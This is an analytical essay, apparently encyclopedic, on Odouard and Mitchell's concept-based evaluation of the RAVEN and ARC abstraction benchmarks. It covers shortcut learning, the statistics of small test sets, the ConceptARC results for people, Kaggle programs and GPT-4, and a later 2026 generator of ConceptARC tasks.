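# Odouard and Mitchell's Concept-Based Evaluation of Abstraction Benchmarks

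## What the paper argues, and the tests it is about

Concept-based evaluation tests whether an AI system has grasped an abstract idea such as sameness or boundary. The tester picks a concept, builds many different problems that use it, and reports a separate score for that concept. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, proposed the method for RAVEN and ARC, two families of visual puzzles that researchers use to measure abstract reasoning in machines. They criticized the usual practice of reporting aggregate accuracy, the percentage of all problems in a test set that a system solves. They argued that a system can score high on this measure without understanding the concepts in the problems. They supported this with small experiments in which two neural networks scored 21 to 29 percentage points lower on new variations of a concept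 than on the ordinary RAVEN test.

Victor Vikram Odouard and Melanie Mitchell wrote the paper at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. It appeared at AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics, a workshop held in Vienna on 24 July 2022 as part of the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022), in *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)*, say the workshop aimed to challenge the use of aggregated metrics to score intelligent systems, and report that the committee accepted 13 of 16 submissions. So the paper had a sympathetic audience and passed a lenient selection process. Odouard and Mitchell present their experiments only as an illustration of the method.

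### How the puzzles work

A RAVEN puzzle is a 3×3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and eight candidate answers. Suppose the first row shows a triangle, a square and a pentagon, all small and black. The second shows a square, a pentagon and a hexagon, all small and white. The third shows a triangle and a square, both large and grey. Along each row the number of sides goes up by one while size and shade stay the same, so the answer is a large grey pentagon. The format comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test of the 1930s. John Raven drew his puzzles by hand, but a computer program generates RAVEN's by picking a layout, then shapes, sizes and shades from short lists of permitted values, and a rule for how they change along the row.

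Chi Zhang and colleagues, who released RAVEN in 2019, generated 70,000 puzzles this way. They used 42,000 for training, 14,000 for validation (checking a system while its developers tune it) and 14,000 for the final test. People averaged 84% on the final test. Since one program made every puzzle, the final 14,000 are an IID (independent and identically distributed) test set. They are new to the system but come from the same distribution as the puzzles it trained on.

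François Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, and in each pair a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input grid, working out the height and width of the output grid and filling every cell correctly. In one of Chollet's examples, the input contains a red shape apart from a blue one, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Chollet allowed three tries and gave no partial credit. He made 1,000 tasks by hand, released 800 and kept 200 private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them.

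### The shortcut in RAVEN

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned positions and ignored shape. An IID test, which draws its pictures from the same distribution as the training set, could not have exposed this, because position would still have predicted shape.

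RAVEN had its own shortcut, in the answer choices. Its program made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is the large grey pentagon from the earlier example, and three of the seven wrong answers change the shape, two the size and two the shade. Then five of the eight choices are pentagons, six are large and six are grey. A solver can find the right answer by picking the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the puzzle. Odouard and Mitchell cite work by Sheng Hu and colleagues, whose networks scored above 90% when given only the answer choices.

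Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020) ran a similar check in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*. A network given only the answer choices scored 80.2%, compared with 72.5% for the same type of network given the whole puzzle and 12.5% for blind guessing. They also tested CoPINet, an earlier network that compares the eight choices with one another and had scored 91.4% on RAVEN. When they altered it to judge each choice separately, its score fell to 18.4%. Their repaired version of the dataset, RAVEN-FAIR, makes each wrong answer by altering any choice already on the list, so the right answer is no longer at the centre of the group. On this version, a network given only the choices scored 17.2%.

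Repairs like this remove a shortcut that somebody has noticed. Odouard and Mitchell wanted a testing method that would also detect shortcuts nobody had noticed.

### Understanding as varied use

Odouard and Mitchell start by saying that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. Chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs, for example, are all barriers. Someone who has that concept can use it to learn how chess pieces move, to sympathise with a friend in debt, or to describe jet lag as hitting a wall. Odouard and Mitchell draw on the psychologist Barsalou (2020), who writes in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* that a concept can be "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". He offers this as the alternative to theories that treat a concept as something fixed, such as a definition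 or a prototype. On his account, a person with the concept of pizza pictures it differently as the occasion requires, rather than having a single picture of it.

A high score on varied problems is evidence of understanding, and the wider the variation, the better the evidence. If a concept just is the competence, a system with the whole competence would understand the concept fully, but no test covers the whole competence. Fifty problems are a small sample of an ability that has no upper limit, and a system could solve all fifty with a set of narrow rules that fails on the fifty-first. The puzzles also test less than Barsalou's formula requires. A RAVEN solver picks one picture out of eight and an ARC solver draws one grid, and neither has to think of a new kind of barrier.

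A network may get a puzzle wrong because it misperceives the shapes, even if it has grasped the concept. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, built another computer-generated family of matrix puzzles, called PGM. In one test, a network was trained on puzzles from the lower half of the range of sizes and shades, then tested on puzzles from the upper half. Its accuracy was 69.3% on puzzles like those in its training set, but 17.2% on the new ones. The rules had not changed, so the researchers suspected that the network could not properly perceive values outside the range it had been trained on.

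### The inference from one case to the rest

Odouard and Mitchell's next premise is that people who read the scores tend to assume that a system which recognises one instance of a concept will recognise others, because a human would. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same habit as a tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy, and they trace it back to research on animals. Experimenters once credited rats with a remarkable ability to tell colours apart in a maze, when the rats were smelling the paint.

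The habit is sound enough when the test-taker is a person. Barrett and colleagues say that anyone who could apply the logical relation XOR ("one or the other, but not both") to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They add that people have limits too, since the same person might be unsure what XOR means when applied to size. So the premise holds as a warning against making the same inference about machines, though it would be too strong as a claim that humans generalise without limit.

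The premise about test sets follows from the stars and moons example. If a shortcut works across the whole distribution that produced the training problems, an IID test can't distinguish a system that uses the shortcut from one that has the ability. This is nearly true by definition, and I see no good reply to it for RAVEN. It matters less when the distribution is very broad, because the test then already contains many uses of each concept, and few shortcuts would work on all of them. RAVEN's distribution is narrow, with a handful of layouts and shapes and a few values for each attribute.

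### Giving up the IID assumption

Odouard and Mitchell therefore recommend choosing the concepts a system should know, then writing sets of questions that use each concept in as many different ways as possible. They acknowledge that this breaks the IID assumption in two ways. The new problems may not come from the training distribution, and they are not independent of one another, since the tester makes them by varying one concept.

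Scores on hand-picked variations have a statistical drawback. An IID score estimates the system's accuracy over the whole distribution, and its margin of error shrinks as the test grows. A score of 80% on RAVEN's 14,000 test puzzles is accurate to within a percentage point. Hand-picked variations aren't sampled from a defined population, so another tester with different ideas about sameness would write different problems and might get a quite different score.

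Odouard and Mitchell say little about who decides what counts as the same concept. They chose variations they believed people would find fairly easy, and left testing people for later. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution to a problem is "in the eye of the beholder", though they think humans often have clear expectations. They say a good test outside the training distribution needs a clear shift away from the training data, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for current models. The last requirement is sensible for deciding where to spend effort but bad for measuring understanding, because keeping only the variations that systems fail guarantees that they will score badly.

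Barsalou holds that people represent the "same" concept differently from one occasion to the next, and that individuals differ widely in what they have stored. If he is right, there is no single human concept of "boundary" to compare a machine's with. But a tester can give the variations to a good number of people and keep those on which most of them agree. Without that step, a low score could mean either that the system lacks the concept or that the variations went beyond what most people would count as the concept.

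### Why ARC needs a different complaint

Odouard and Mitchell's conclusion, a warning against accuracy on IID test sets, covers both families of puzzles. The term "IID" describes RAVEN exactly but not ARC, as they partly acknowledge when they write that Chollet designed ARC to avoid the pitfalls of earlier datasets. He invented all of ARC's hidden tasks himself rather than generating them with a program. The public and private tasks presumably share his tastes, but each has its own rule, so a system cannot solve them by learning the statistics of thousands of near-copies. ARC also has no answer choices from which a system could infer the answer. Mitchell's earlier survey, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), presents ARC as a promising benchmark.

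Two complaints remain. The first is that ARC's score does not show which concepts a system can handle. Chollet lists the kinds of knowledge that ARC draws on, among them objects, counting, symmetry and containment, but he scores a system by the fraction of tasks it solves. A program that scores 20% may have solved every task about symmetry and none about containment, or a few of each. The second complaint is that a program may solve a task by a rule other than the intended one. In the task with the red and blue shapes, a program could follow the rule "slide the red shape until it hits anything". It would draw the correct grid as long as no other shape, such as a green one, was in the path.

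Chollet had said much of this himself in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had established its validity, meaning how well a score predicts success at anything else, and that overlap between tasks might allow unintelligent shortcuts. He expected public competitions to expose such shortcuts. Concept-based evaluation tests for them directly, one concept at a time.

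### Earlier work with the same aim

Odouard and Mitchell write that neither RAVEN nor ARC, nor any other abstraction dataset they knew of, tests systems on systematic variations of a concept. PGM, the dataset by Barrett and colleagues, is very nearly a counterexample. Barrett and colleagues open their paper with almost the same argument. They write that to find out whether a model has the notion of "monotonically increasing", we can train it on puzzles where the number or size of shapes increases, then test it on puzzles where only the shade does. Four years later, Odouard and Mitchell picked progression as one of their two concepts for RAVEN.

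PGM puts the idea into practice through eight pairings of training and test sets. One is an ordinary IID split, and each of the other seven withholds something from training. In the pairing called held-out shape-colour, no training puzzle has a rule about the colour of shapes, and every test puzzle has at least one. The PGM researchers' best network scored 59.1% on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on but 12.5% on the test, which is exactly chance. The drop was smaller, from 63.9% to 41.9%, when the test only combined familiar rules in new pairs. On the ordinary split, the same network scored 62.6%, and Benny and colleagues later reached 93.4% with MRNet, one of the two networks that Odouard and Mitchell went on to test. On held-out shape-colour, MRNet scored 16.9%. These results, published before the 2022 paper, clearly show that aggregate accuracy can rise sharply while the ability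 to apply known relations to a new attribute barely improves.

PGM does not give a score for each concept. The held-out shape-colour test covers progression, XOR and three other relations, but gives a single score for all five. Barrett and colleagues broke some results down by relation (64.7% for OR and 53.2% for XOR, on puzzles with a single rule), but only for ordinary puzzles. Their method also requires training a new copy of the network for every pairing, whereas a tester can give a set of concept variations to a finished system. The claim of novelty is therefore right about the format but overstates how new the idea is. Odouard and Mitchell cite the PGM paper, but only for its puzzles. They also cite *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN* (2020), by Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, in a list of attempts to solve such puzzles, but do not compare their own approach with its treatment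 of generalisation.

Research on language had got further. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) object that a single aggregate statistic hides where a model fails, and offer a tool called CheckList instead. The tester lists capabilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and uses templates to generate many short test sentences for each. One model they tested, BERT, had 92.7% accuracy on a standard test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, but failed 74% of the cases built like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." CheckList contains no abstraction puzzles, so it doesn't contradict the claim as worded. But it already had the main parts of the method: capabilities chosen in advance, many cases for each, a separate score for each, and no need to retrain the system. Odouard and Mitchell's contribution was to apply this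 method to visual puzzles, where testers have no equivalent of a grammar book to help them choose which concepts to test.

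## The two experiments of 2022 and what their numbers support

### Two networks on RAVEN

Odouard and Mitchell ran their larger trial on RAVEN, using two neural networks whose developers had published the code. Benny and colleagues built the first, MRNet, to examine every picture at three resolutions, from fine to coarse, and then check whether the rows or columns of the puzzle share a pattern. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) presents the second, SCL, as a network that learns general relations. SCL first picks out the objects in each picture, then reads off their attributes, and finally looks for relations among the values of an attribute across the puzzle. This last stage applies the same calculation to every attribute, so SCL cannot learn "getting darker" and "getting bigger" separately, and training pushes it towards a single notion of progression.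 SCL is therefore the harder test of the claim that high scorers lack the concepts.

Odouard and Mitchell used five of RAVEN's seven layouts: one object in the centre, a 2×2 grid, a 3×3 grid, one shape inside another, and a grid of small shapes inside a larger one. To save time, they left out the two that split each picture into halves. They trained both networks on 30,000 puzzles and tested them on 10,000 others from the same five layouts. Then they made 290 new puzzles by hand: 210 Sameness puzzles, in which one or more attributes stay constant along each row, and 80 Progression puzzles, in which one or more attributes increase or decrease. The training puzzles had included these relations, and both networks had solved some ordinary puzzles that used them.

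| | Ordinary RAVEN test (10,000) | Sameness (210) | Progression (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |
| People | 84% (all seven layouts) | not tested | not tested |
| Blind guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both networks stayed far above chance on the new puzzles, so they carried over a good part of what they had learned. Only SCL had beaten people on the ordinary puzzles. MRNet's 73% is well below the 84.0% that Benny and colleagues reported for it on the whole of RAVEN. Part of the gap comes from the two missing layouts, which are MRNet's best. On RAVEN-FAIR, the repaired version of the dataset, it solved almost 99% of the puzzles in each, and its average drops from 86.8% to 82.0% without them. The smaller training set may explain some of the rest. SCL's figures are much closer to the published ones, which Wu and colleagues' results put at an average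 of 89.5% for the same five layouts, so poor training probably doesn't explain SCL's drop on the new puzzles.

RAVEN's flawed answer choices are not the reason either. Both networks score each choice separately, so they cannot find the answer by comparing the choices. Wu and colleagues had checked this for SCL by blanking out the question's eight pictures. SCL's score fell to 12.2%, while CoPINet, which does compare the choices, still reached 95.0%.

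Odouard and Mitchell show eight of the new puzzles and say which ones each network solved. Both networks solved a Sameness puzzle in which nothing changes along a row, and another in which only the shade stays constant. Both failed when number and shape stayed constant, and also failed a puzzle in which every picture shows one object inside another of the same shape. This last puzzle fits the set's description only loosely, because the solver has to compare two objects within a picture rather than three pictures along a row.

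Both networks solved the Progression puzzle in which a single polygon gains sides along the row and the one in which the outer figure changes size. When several polygons in different positions gained sides together, only SCL chose correctly, while MRNet failed. Neither network solved the puzzle with a progression in the number of objects.

### Are the drops larger than chance?

A set of 80 or 210 puzzles may, by chance, be harder than is typical of its kind. If each puzzle is an independent draw, a score of p on n puzzles has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. For MRNet on Sameness, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 210) = 0.034, so the margin is about 7 percentage points. The margin is about 11 points on the 80 Progression puzzles and less than one point on the 10,000 ordinary puzzles. The smallest of the four drops, SCL's 21 points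 on Progression, is still twice its margin.

However, variations on one concept are not independent samples. If a system tends to get the puzzles in a group all right or all wrong, we learn little more from ten of them than from one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct standard errors for questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times on a test that repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages.

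With a correction of 1.88, all four drops on the new RAVEN puzzles would still exceed their margins of error. With a correction of 3.05, the two Sameness drops would still do so, but the margins on Progression would grow past 30 points and exceed both drops there. The published totals don't show which correction is right, so the Sameness result is well supported and the Progression result is probable. The agreement between the two networks adds less support than it seems to, because they answered the same puzzles and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores.

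The margins of error are also too wide to support any comparison between the two concepts. SCL did 6 points better on Progression than on Sameness, and MRNet did 5 points worse, but each difference has a margin of error of at least 12 points. So 290 puzzles were too few for the concept-by-concept comparison that the method is meant to provide.

### Another explanation for the drop

Odouard and Mitchell take the drops to indicate that the networks' grasp of the two concepts is lacking. But the new puzzles may also have depended on features that no rule involved in training. Odouard and Mitchell list the attributes available for a Sameness puzzle as shape, size, shade, position, row, column, number, angle, and whether one object is inside or outside another. According to Wu and colleagues, RAVEN's rules apply to size, shape, shade, position and number. Row and column are parts of position,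 which leaves angle and inside/outside without a rule. If angles varied in the training puzzles but never affected the answer, the networks would have learned to ignore them.

A minority of such puzzles could produce the whole drop. Suppose SCL solved 89% of the Sameness puzzles with familiar attributes and guessed on the rest. It would score 62% if about 35% of the puzzles had unfamiliar attributes. For Progression, 27% would be enough. Odouard and Mitchell don't break down the scores by attribute, so their concept scores have the same fault as aggregate accuracy. A score of 62% on Sameness does not show which kinds of sameness SCL can handle. They put the puzzles online, so other researchers could sort them by attribute and run the comparison.

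The sample puzzles suggest that unfamiliar attributes only partly explain the networks' failures. Both networks failed the samples that used number and shape, even though both attributes are familiar and Wu and colleagues mention progressions in number among RAVEN's own rules. But each sample is a single puzzle, and SCL gets about one in nine ordinary puzzles wrong.

The networks may also have made errors because some attributes followed no rule. In RAVEN's simplest layout, the object's shape, size and shade each follow a rule. In a puzzle where only the shade stays constant, the other attributes presumably vary at random, which did not happen in the networks' training puzzles for that layout. Wu and colleagues tested SCL on such puzzles in four layouts. After training with three rules per object, its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on three of the layouts when only one rule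 remained. On the fourth, with one shape inside another, it fell from 99.2% to 77.9%. That layout is one of the five that Odouard and Mitchell used.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues provides the most informative evidence about SCL. They removed one pairing of relation and attribute, such as progression in shade, from the training puzzles, then tested the network on puzzles that all contained it. In that example, SCL still trained on progressions in size and on other rules about shade. Across nine such pairings, it averaged 90.0%, about 2 points below its score on puzzles like those it had trained on, while CoPINet averaged 34.7%. SCL scored 90% to 93% on the three pairings that involved progression and 84% to 92% on the three that involved constancy, which is the same concept as sameness.

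These tests were concept variations, since each applied a known relation in a new way. SCL passed them two years before Odouard and Mitchell judged its grasp to be lacking, and they do not discuss the earlier result. The two findings are compatible if SCL can extend a relation to any attribute it has learned to read in training, but not to one it has learned to ignore. Researchers could settle this by training SCL on puzzles in which angle follows some other rule, then testing it on puzzles about sameness of angle.

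MRNet had shown much less of this ability. When Benny and colleagues trained it on PGM puzzles without any rules about the type of line, it scored 30.1% on puzzles that had such rules. It scored 19.2% when the sizes and shades went beyond the range in its training set. Its low scores on the new RAVEN puzzles are consistent with these results.

Odouard and Mitchell would probably answer that understanding sameness means being able to apply it to angles, and that someone who knows what "the same" means needs no practice with angles. This answer is good enough for anyone deciding whether to trust a network with new kinds of problem, because the cause of a failure hardly matters to them. It is weaker as an explanation of why the networks failed, because they may not have perceived the angles. The networks were trained only on 30,000 puzzles, whereas people could see angles long before they tried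 a matrix puzzle.

We also don't know how well people would have done on the new puzzles, since their average of 84% comes from ordinary RAVEN puzzles. If people had scored 95% on the new ones, SCL's 62% and 68% would be clearly worse. If they had scored 70%, perhaps because one constant attribute is hard to spot when everything else varies, much of the drop would be due to the puzzles being harder. The experiment shows that high accuracy on RAVEN's test set did not carry over to these 290 puzzles. To show that the networks lack a concept people have, we would also need human scores on these puzzles and a breakdown by attribute.

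### Twenty-six tasks on ARC

The ARC experiment was much smaller. Odouard and Mitchell tested a program they call ARC-Kaggle2, which came second in a 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The program had solved 19% of the competition's hidden tasks, with three guesses allowed per task.

Odouard and Mitchell started from tasks that the program had solved and worked out which concepts a person might have used to solve them. In one task, the solver has to find the colour of the topmost stripe. They wrote 14 variations on the concept of top and bottom, including one that asks the solver to extract the topmost object and another that asks it to move an object below a stripe. In the other task, all the objects move to a red boundary. Its 12 variations include one in which the solver extracts the horizontal stripe that reaches a vertical blue boundary, and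 one in which every object moves to the closest outer vertical boundary.

ARC-Kaggle2 solved 4 of the 14 top/bottom tasks (29%) and 1 of the 12 boundary tasks (8%). Odouard and Mitchell call the first result "somewhat better" than the program's 19% on the hidden tasks and the second "significantly worse".

With so few tasks, the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable. For 1 success in 12, it gives a range from −7% to 24%, although a success rate can't be negative. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests to see how often such ranges contain the true value. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100% and works well for small samples.

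The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 12% to 55% for the top/bottom tasks and from about 1.5% to 35% for the boundary tasks. Both intervals contain the benchmark figure of 19%, which is itself uncertain. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) say in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that the contest used only 100 of the hidden tasks. With 100 tasks, the interval for the benchmark figure is about 13% to 28%.

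A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose ARC-Kaggle2 could solve 19% of all boundary tasks, the same as its contest score. The chance that it would solve none of 12 is 0.81¹², or 8%, and the chance that it would solve exactly one is 12 × 0.19 × 0.81¹¹, or 22%. It would therefore do as badly as it did, or worse, about 30% of the time. Similarly, a program with a true rate of 19% would solve 4 or more of 14 top/bottom tasks about 27% of the time. The program's results on the two concepts don't clearly differ from each other either. If the concepts were equally hard for it, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of top/bottom about 21% of the time.

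The phrase "significantly worse" therefore has no statistical support. Odouard and Mitchell put little weight on it, since they offer the result only as an illustration. They would have needed about 80 boundary tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall from 19% to 8%.

Even with more tasks, 19% would have been the wrong standard, because it is an average over hidden tasks about many concepts, some of them very hard. A new set of boundary tasks could be easier or harder than those tasks for reasons unrelated to boundaries. Moskvichev and colleagues report that the same program solved 30% and 47% of the test inputs for two boundary concepts on the easier tasks of 2023.

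Each task also tests more than the concept in its label. A program must compare distances to move objects to the closest boundary, and it must separate a stripe that reaches a boundary from the other stripes to extract it. ARC-Kaggle2 could have failed on either of these steps while handling the boundary correctly, and twelve tasks are too few to tell which step caused its failures.

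## From two concepts to sixteen, and then to 1,600 tasks

Odouard and Mitchell planned to follow their 2022 experiments with larger sets of problems, and to test people on them. They did both for ARC with Arseny Moskvichev, and the three published the result, ConceptARC, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2023.

They chose 16 concepts and made 10 tasks for each by hand. Every task has three test inputs, while ARC tasks usually have one, so there are 30 test inputs per concept and 480 in all. Each concept was already central to at least one of Chollet's published tasks. They made the new tasks easier than his because many of his are hard even for people.

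### Three tasks about sameness

The ten tasks built around sameness, which make up its concept group, vary widely. In one task, the solver keeps the objects that have the same shape and deletes the rest. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in half, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left one if they differ.

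A program with the rule "delete the odd shape out" could solve the first task but not the third, where the solver has to compare two whole pictures and then decide what to copy. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a solver that gets most or all of the tasks in such a group right probably has a rich understanding of the concept.

Odouard and Mitchell admit that a few tasks are flawed. Some are ambiguous, with more than one reasonable answer. Others allow a shortcut, such as when the right answer is a copy of the input, which the Kaggle programs may produce by default. They reply that no shortcut is likely to solve most of the tasks in a group. This argument defends high scores well, but it is weaker for low ones, because part of a 20% score on a concept may come from copying.

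### People and programs on the same tasks

The researchers recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short jobs for pay. Most participants saw one test input from each of 17 tasks, in a session of about 45 minutes. Two of the tasks were for practice. Three others were "minimal" tasks, the simplest uses of a concept that the researchers could devise, included to catch people who were not trying. The researchers excluded 55 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations of their solutions, and 12 more for failing at least two minimal tasks. The remaining 415 people usually provided 8 to 14 answers for each test input.

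They also tested three machine solvers. Two were the winner and the runner-up of the 2020 Kaggle contest, and Odouard and Mitchell had tested the runner-up in 2022. Each of these two programs has a fixed list of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating the grid, splitting it into separate objects or extracting the largest object. It searches for a sequence of operations that turns every example input into the matching output, then runs that sequence on the test input. The winner has 142 operations. Its author wrote, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." The runner-up has 50 operations and searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates.

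The third solver was OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It read each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, after a short prompt with almost no instructions. People and programs each had three guesses per test input, and the table gives their output accuracy in percent.

| Concept | People | Kaggle winner | Kaggle runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and Below | 90 | 70 | 33 | 23 |
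| Center | 94 | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| Clean Up | 97 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Complete Shape | 85 | 47 | 30 | 23 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Extend To Boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Extract Objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 |
| Filled and Not Filled | 96 | 73 | 43 | 17 |
| Horizontal and Vertical | 91 | 43 | 10 | 27 |
| Inside and Outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| Move To Boundary | 91 | 37 | 30 | 20 |
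| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Same and Different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 |
| Top and Bottom 3D | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| **Average** | **91** | **51** | **28** | **19** |

The human column provides a baseline that the 2022 experiments lacked. People solved at least 83% of the inputs for every concept, so the programs' low scores can't be explained by the variations being too obscure. The human average of 91% depends on allowing three guesses. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 73% on the first attempt.

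Many human errors were also near misses. In one Copy task, a participant correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original. The participant clearly understood the idea of copying but got no credit. The programs' errors were harder to interpret.

All the machine scores date from 2023, and GPT-4's depended partly on the prompt. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and one solved example, which raised its average to 33%. They also gave the 48 minimal tasks as pictures to GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, and it solved only about a quarter of them.

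The minimal tasks also help test whether a solver that can handle the simplest use of a concept can handle harder ones. In the same retest, GPT-4 fell from 69% on the minimal tasks, given as text, to 33% on the regular ones. The Kaggle winner fell from 81% to 52%. People went from 95% to 91%, although the first figure includes participants whom the researchers later excluded. The two programs' drops are better evidence of poor generalisation than their low averages, because they compare each program with itself on the same 16 concepts. People's small drop also suggests that the regular tasks are not much harder in themselves.

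### What a concept score depends on

The two Kaggle programs scored 21% and 19% in the contest, but their scores on ConceptARC are 23 points apart. The gap is wider mostly because ConceptARC's tasks are easier. Both programs had failed about four-fifths of the contest's tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear. A single average over ConceptARC would have shown the gap just as well.

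The concept groups show where the winner outperforms the runner-up. The winner leads by 47 points on Inside and Outside and on Top and Bottom 3D, ties on Extract Objects and is slightly behind on Copy. A developer could use this to decide which operations to add to the runner-up's list.

Individual scores are harder to interpret. The runner-up scored 8% on "boundary" in 2022, then 47% on Extend To Boundary and 30% on Move To Boundary. Chance could account for much of the rise, but the tasks had changed too. Some of the 2022 tasks required extracting a stripe, which is different from extending a line or moving an object.

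Top and bottom is a clearer case. In ConceptARC, Top and Bottom 2D tests which object is higher on the grid, and Top and Bottom 3D tests which of two overlapping objects is in front. The runner-up scored 57% on the first and 3% on the second. Even if it always solved either all three of a task's inputs or none of them, so that the result amounted to about six tasks out of ten against none, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 1% of the time.

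English uses the same words for both relations. If the testers had treated them as one concept, the program would have scored 30%, almost the same as its 2022 score of 29% on "top/bottom", and nobody would have known that it could handle one meaning but not the other. As in Odouard and Mitchell's RAVEN results, how much a concept score hides depends on how the testers define the concept and which uses of it they think of.

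Ten tasks are also a small sample of any concept. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points if all 30 inputs are independent, and about 31 points if the three inputs of a task always succeed or fail together. The scores are precise enough to distinguish people from the programs of 2023, but not to rank most of the concepts by how well a single program does on them.

### A generator for 1,600 tasks

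Moskvichev and colleagues made their tasks by hand because they did not believe that a program could produce interesting and diverse variations on a concept unless it already understood the concept in a general way. The purpose of the benchmark was to encourage people to build such a program.

In November 2026, a team including two Santa Fe Institute researchers released a generator that makes such variations by the thousand. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes how it builds each task from three parts: a layout that determines what is on the input grid, a selector that picks out some of the objects, and an action that changes them. Suppose the layout is a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots scattered across the grid. With the selector "objects inside the rectangle" and the action "recolour green", this becomes a task about Inside and Outside. Changing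 the selector to "objects above a reference object" makes it a task about Above and Below. For each concept, the generator allows only the combinations that express it.

The team used the generator to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Each task is a small program that can produce any number of grids, and the team gave each one three examples and ten test inputs. A reviewer checked every task and found that 6.2% were inconsistent or ambiguous. After corrections, 1,596 of the 1,600 tasks passed a second check, and the team revised the other four. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts picked the right one from the list 97% of the time.

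People supplied the understanding of the concepts that the generator lacks. They wrote the function that tests whether one object is inside another, the rules about which parts fit together, and the checks that reject trivial tasks. The 2023 forecast was therefore right that the understanding has to come from somewhere, but it underestimated how much a modest number of hand-written parts could produce. These parts are enough to reproduce all 160 of the original ConceptARC tasks, though the generator cannot produce a kind of sameness that nobody has written a function for.

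### The same concepts, different scores

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team chose only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that others could repeat the results. The scores therefore don't measure how well the strongest proprietary models would do. Each model had one attempt at each input, and the team averaged three runs.

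The best model was Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 63.5%. The next two were Gemma-4-31B at 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B at 45.4%. The team also ran the models on the original ConceptARC, where Qwen3.5-27B scored 87%. The gap between its scores on the two benchmarks is much larger for some concepts than for others.

| Concept | ConceptARC (10 tasks) | ConceptARC-100 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
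| Center | 98 | 83 |
| Extend To Boundary | 94 | 81 |
| Complete Shape | 79 | 77 |
| Above and Below | 93 | 73 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 94 | 66 |
| Order | 73 | 40 |
| Same and Different | 96 | 36 |
| Count | 91 | 33 |
| All 16 concepts | 87 | 63 |

Same and Different was the model's second-best concept on the old tasks and its second-worst on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the old tasks, which have been public since 2023, may have been in the models' training data. They also point to a difference in the counting tasks, where the original benchmark usually shows the answer as a bar on its own and the new one lays coloured bars or stripes over the input grid.

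Contamination could well explain part of the drop, but it doesn't by itself explain why the drop is so uneven. If the model had memorised the old tasks in general, its score on Complete Shape should also have fallen sharply, but it fell by only 2 points. The new tasks themselves probably account for much of the 58-point fall on Count and the 59-point fall on Same and Different. The team judged the new tasks to be no harder than the old ones but didn't test them on people, so there is no human baseline to confirm this. The results from the two benchmarks support opposite conclusions about whether this model understands counting, even though the benchmarks share a list of concepts.

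### One input right, but not all ten

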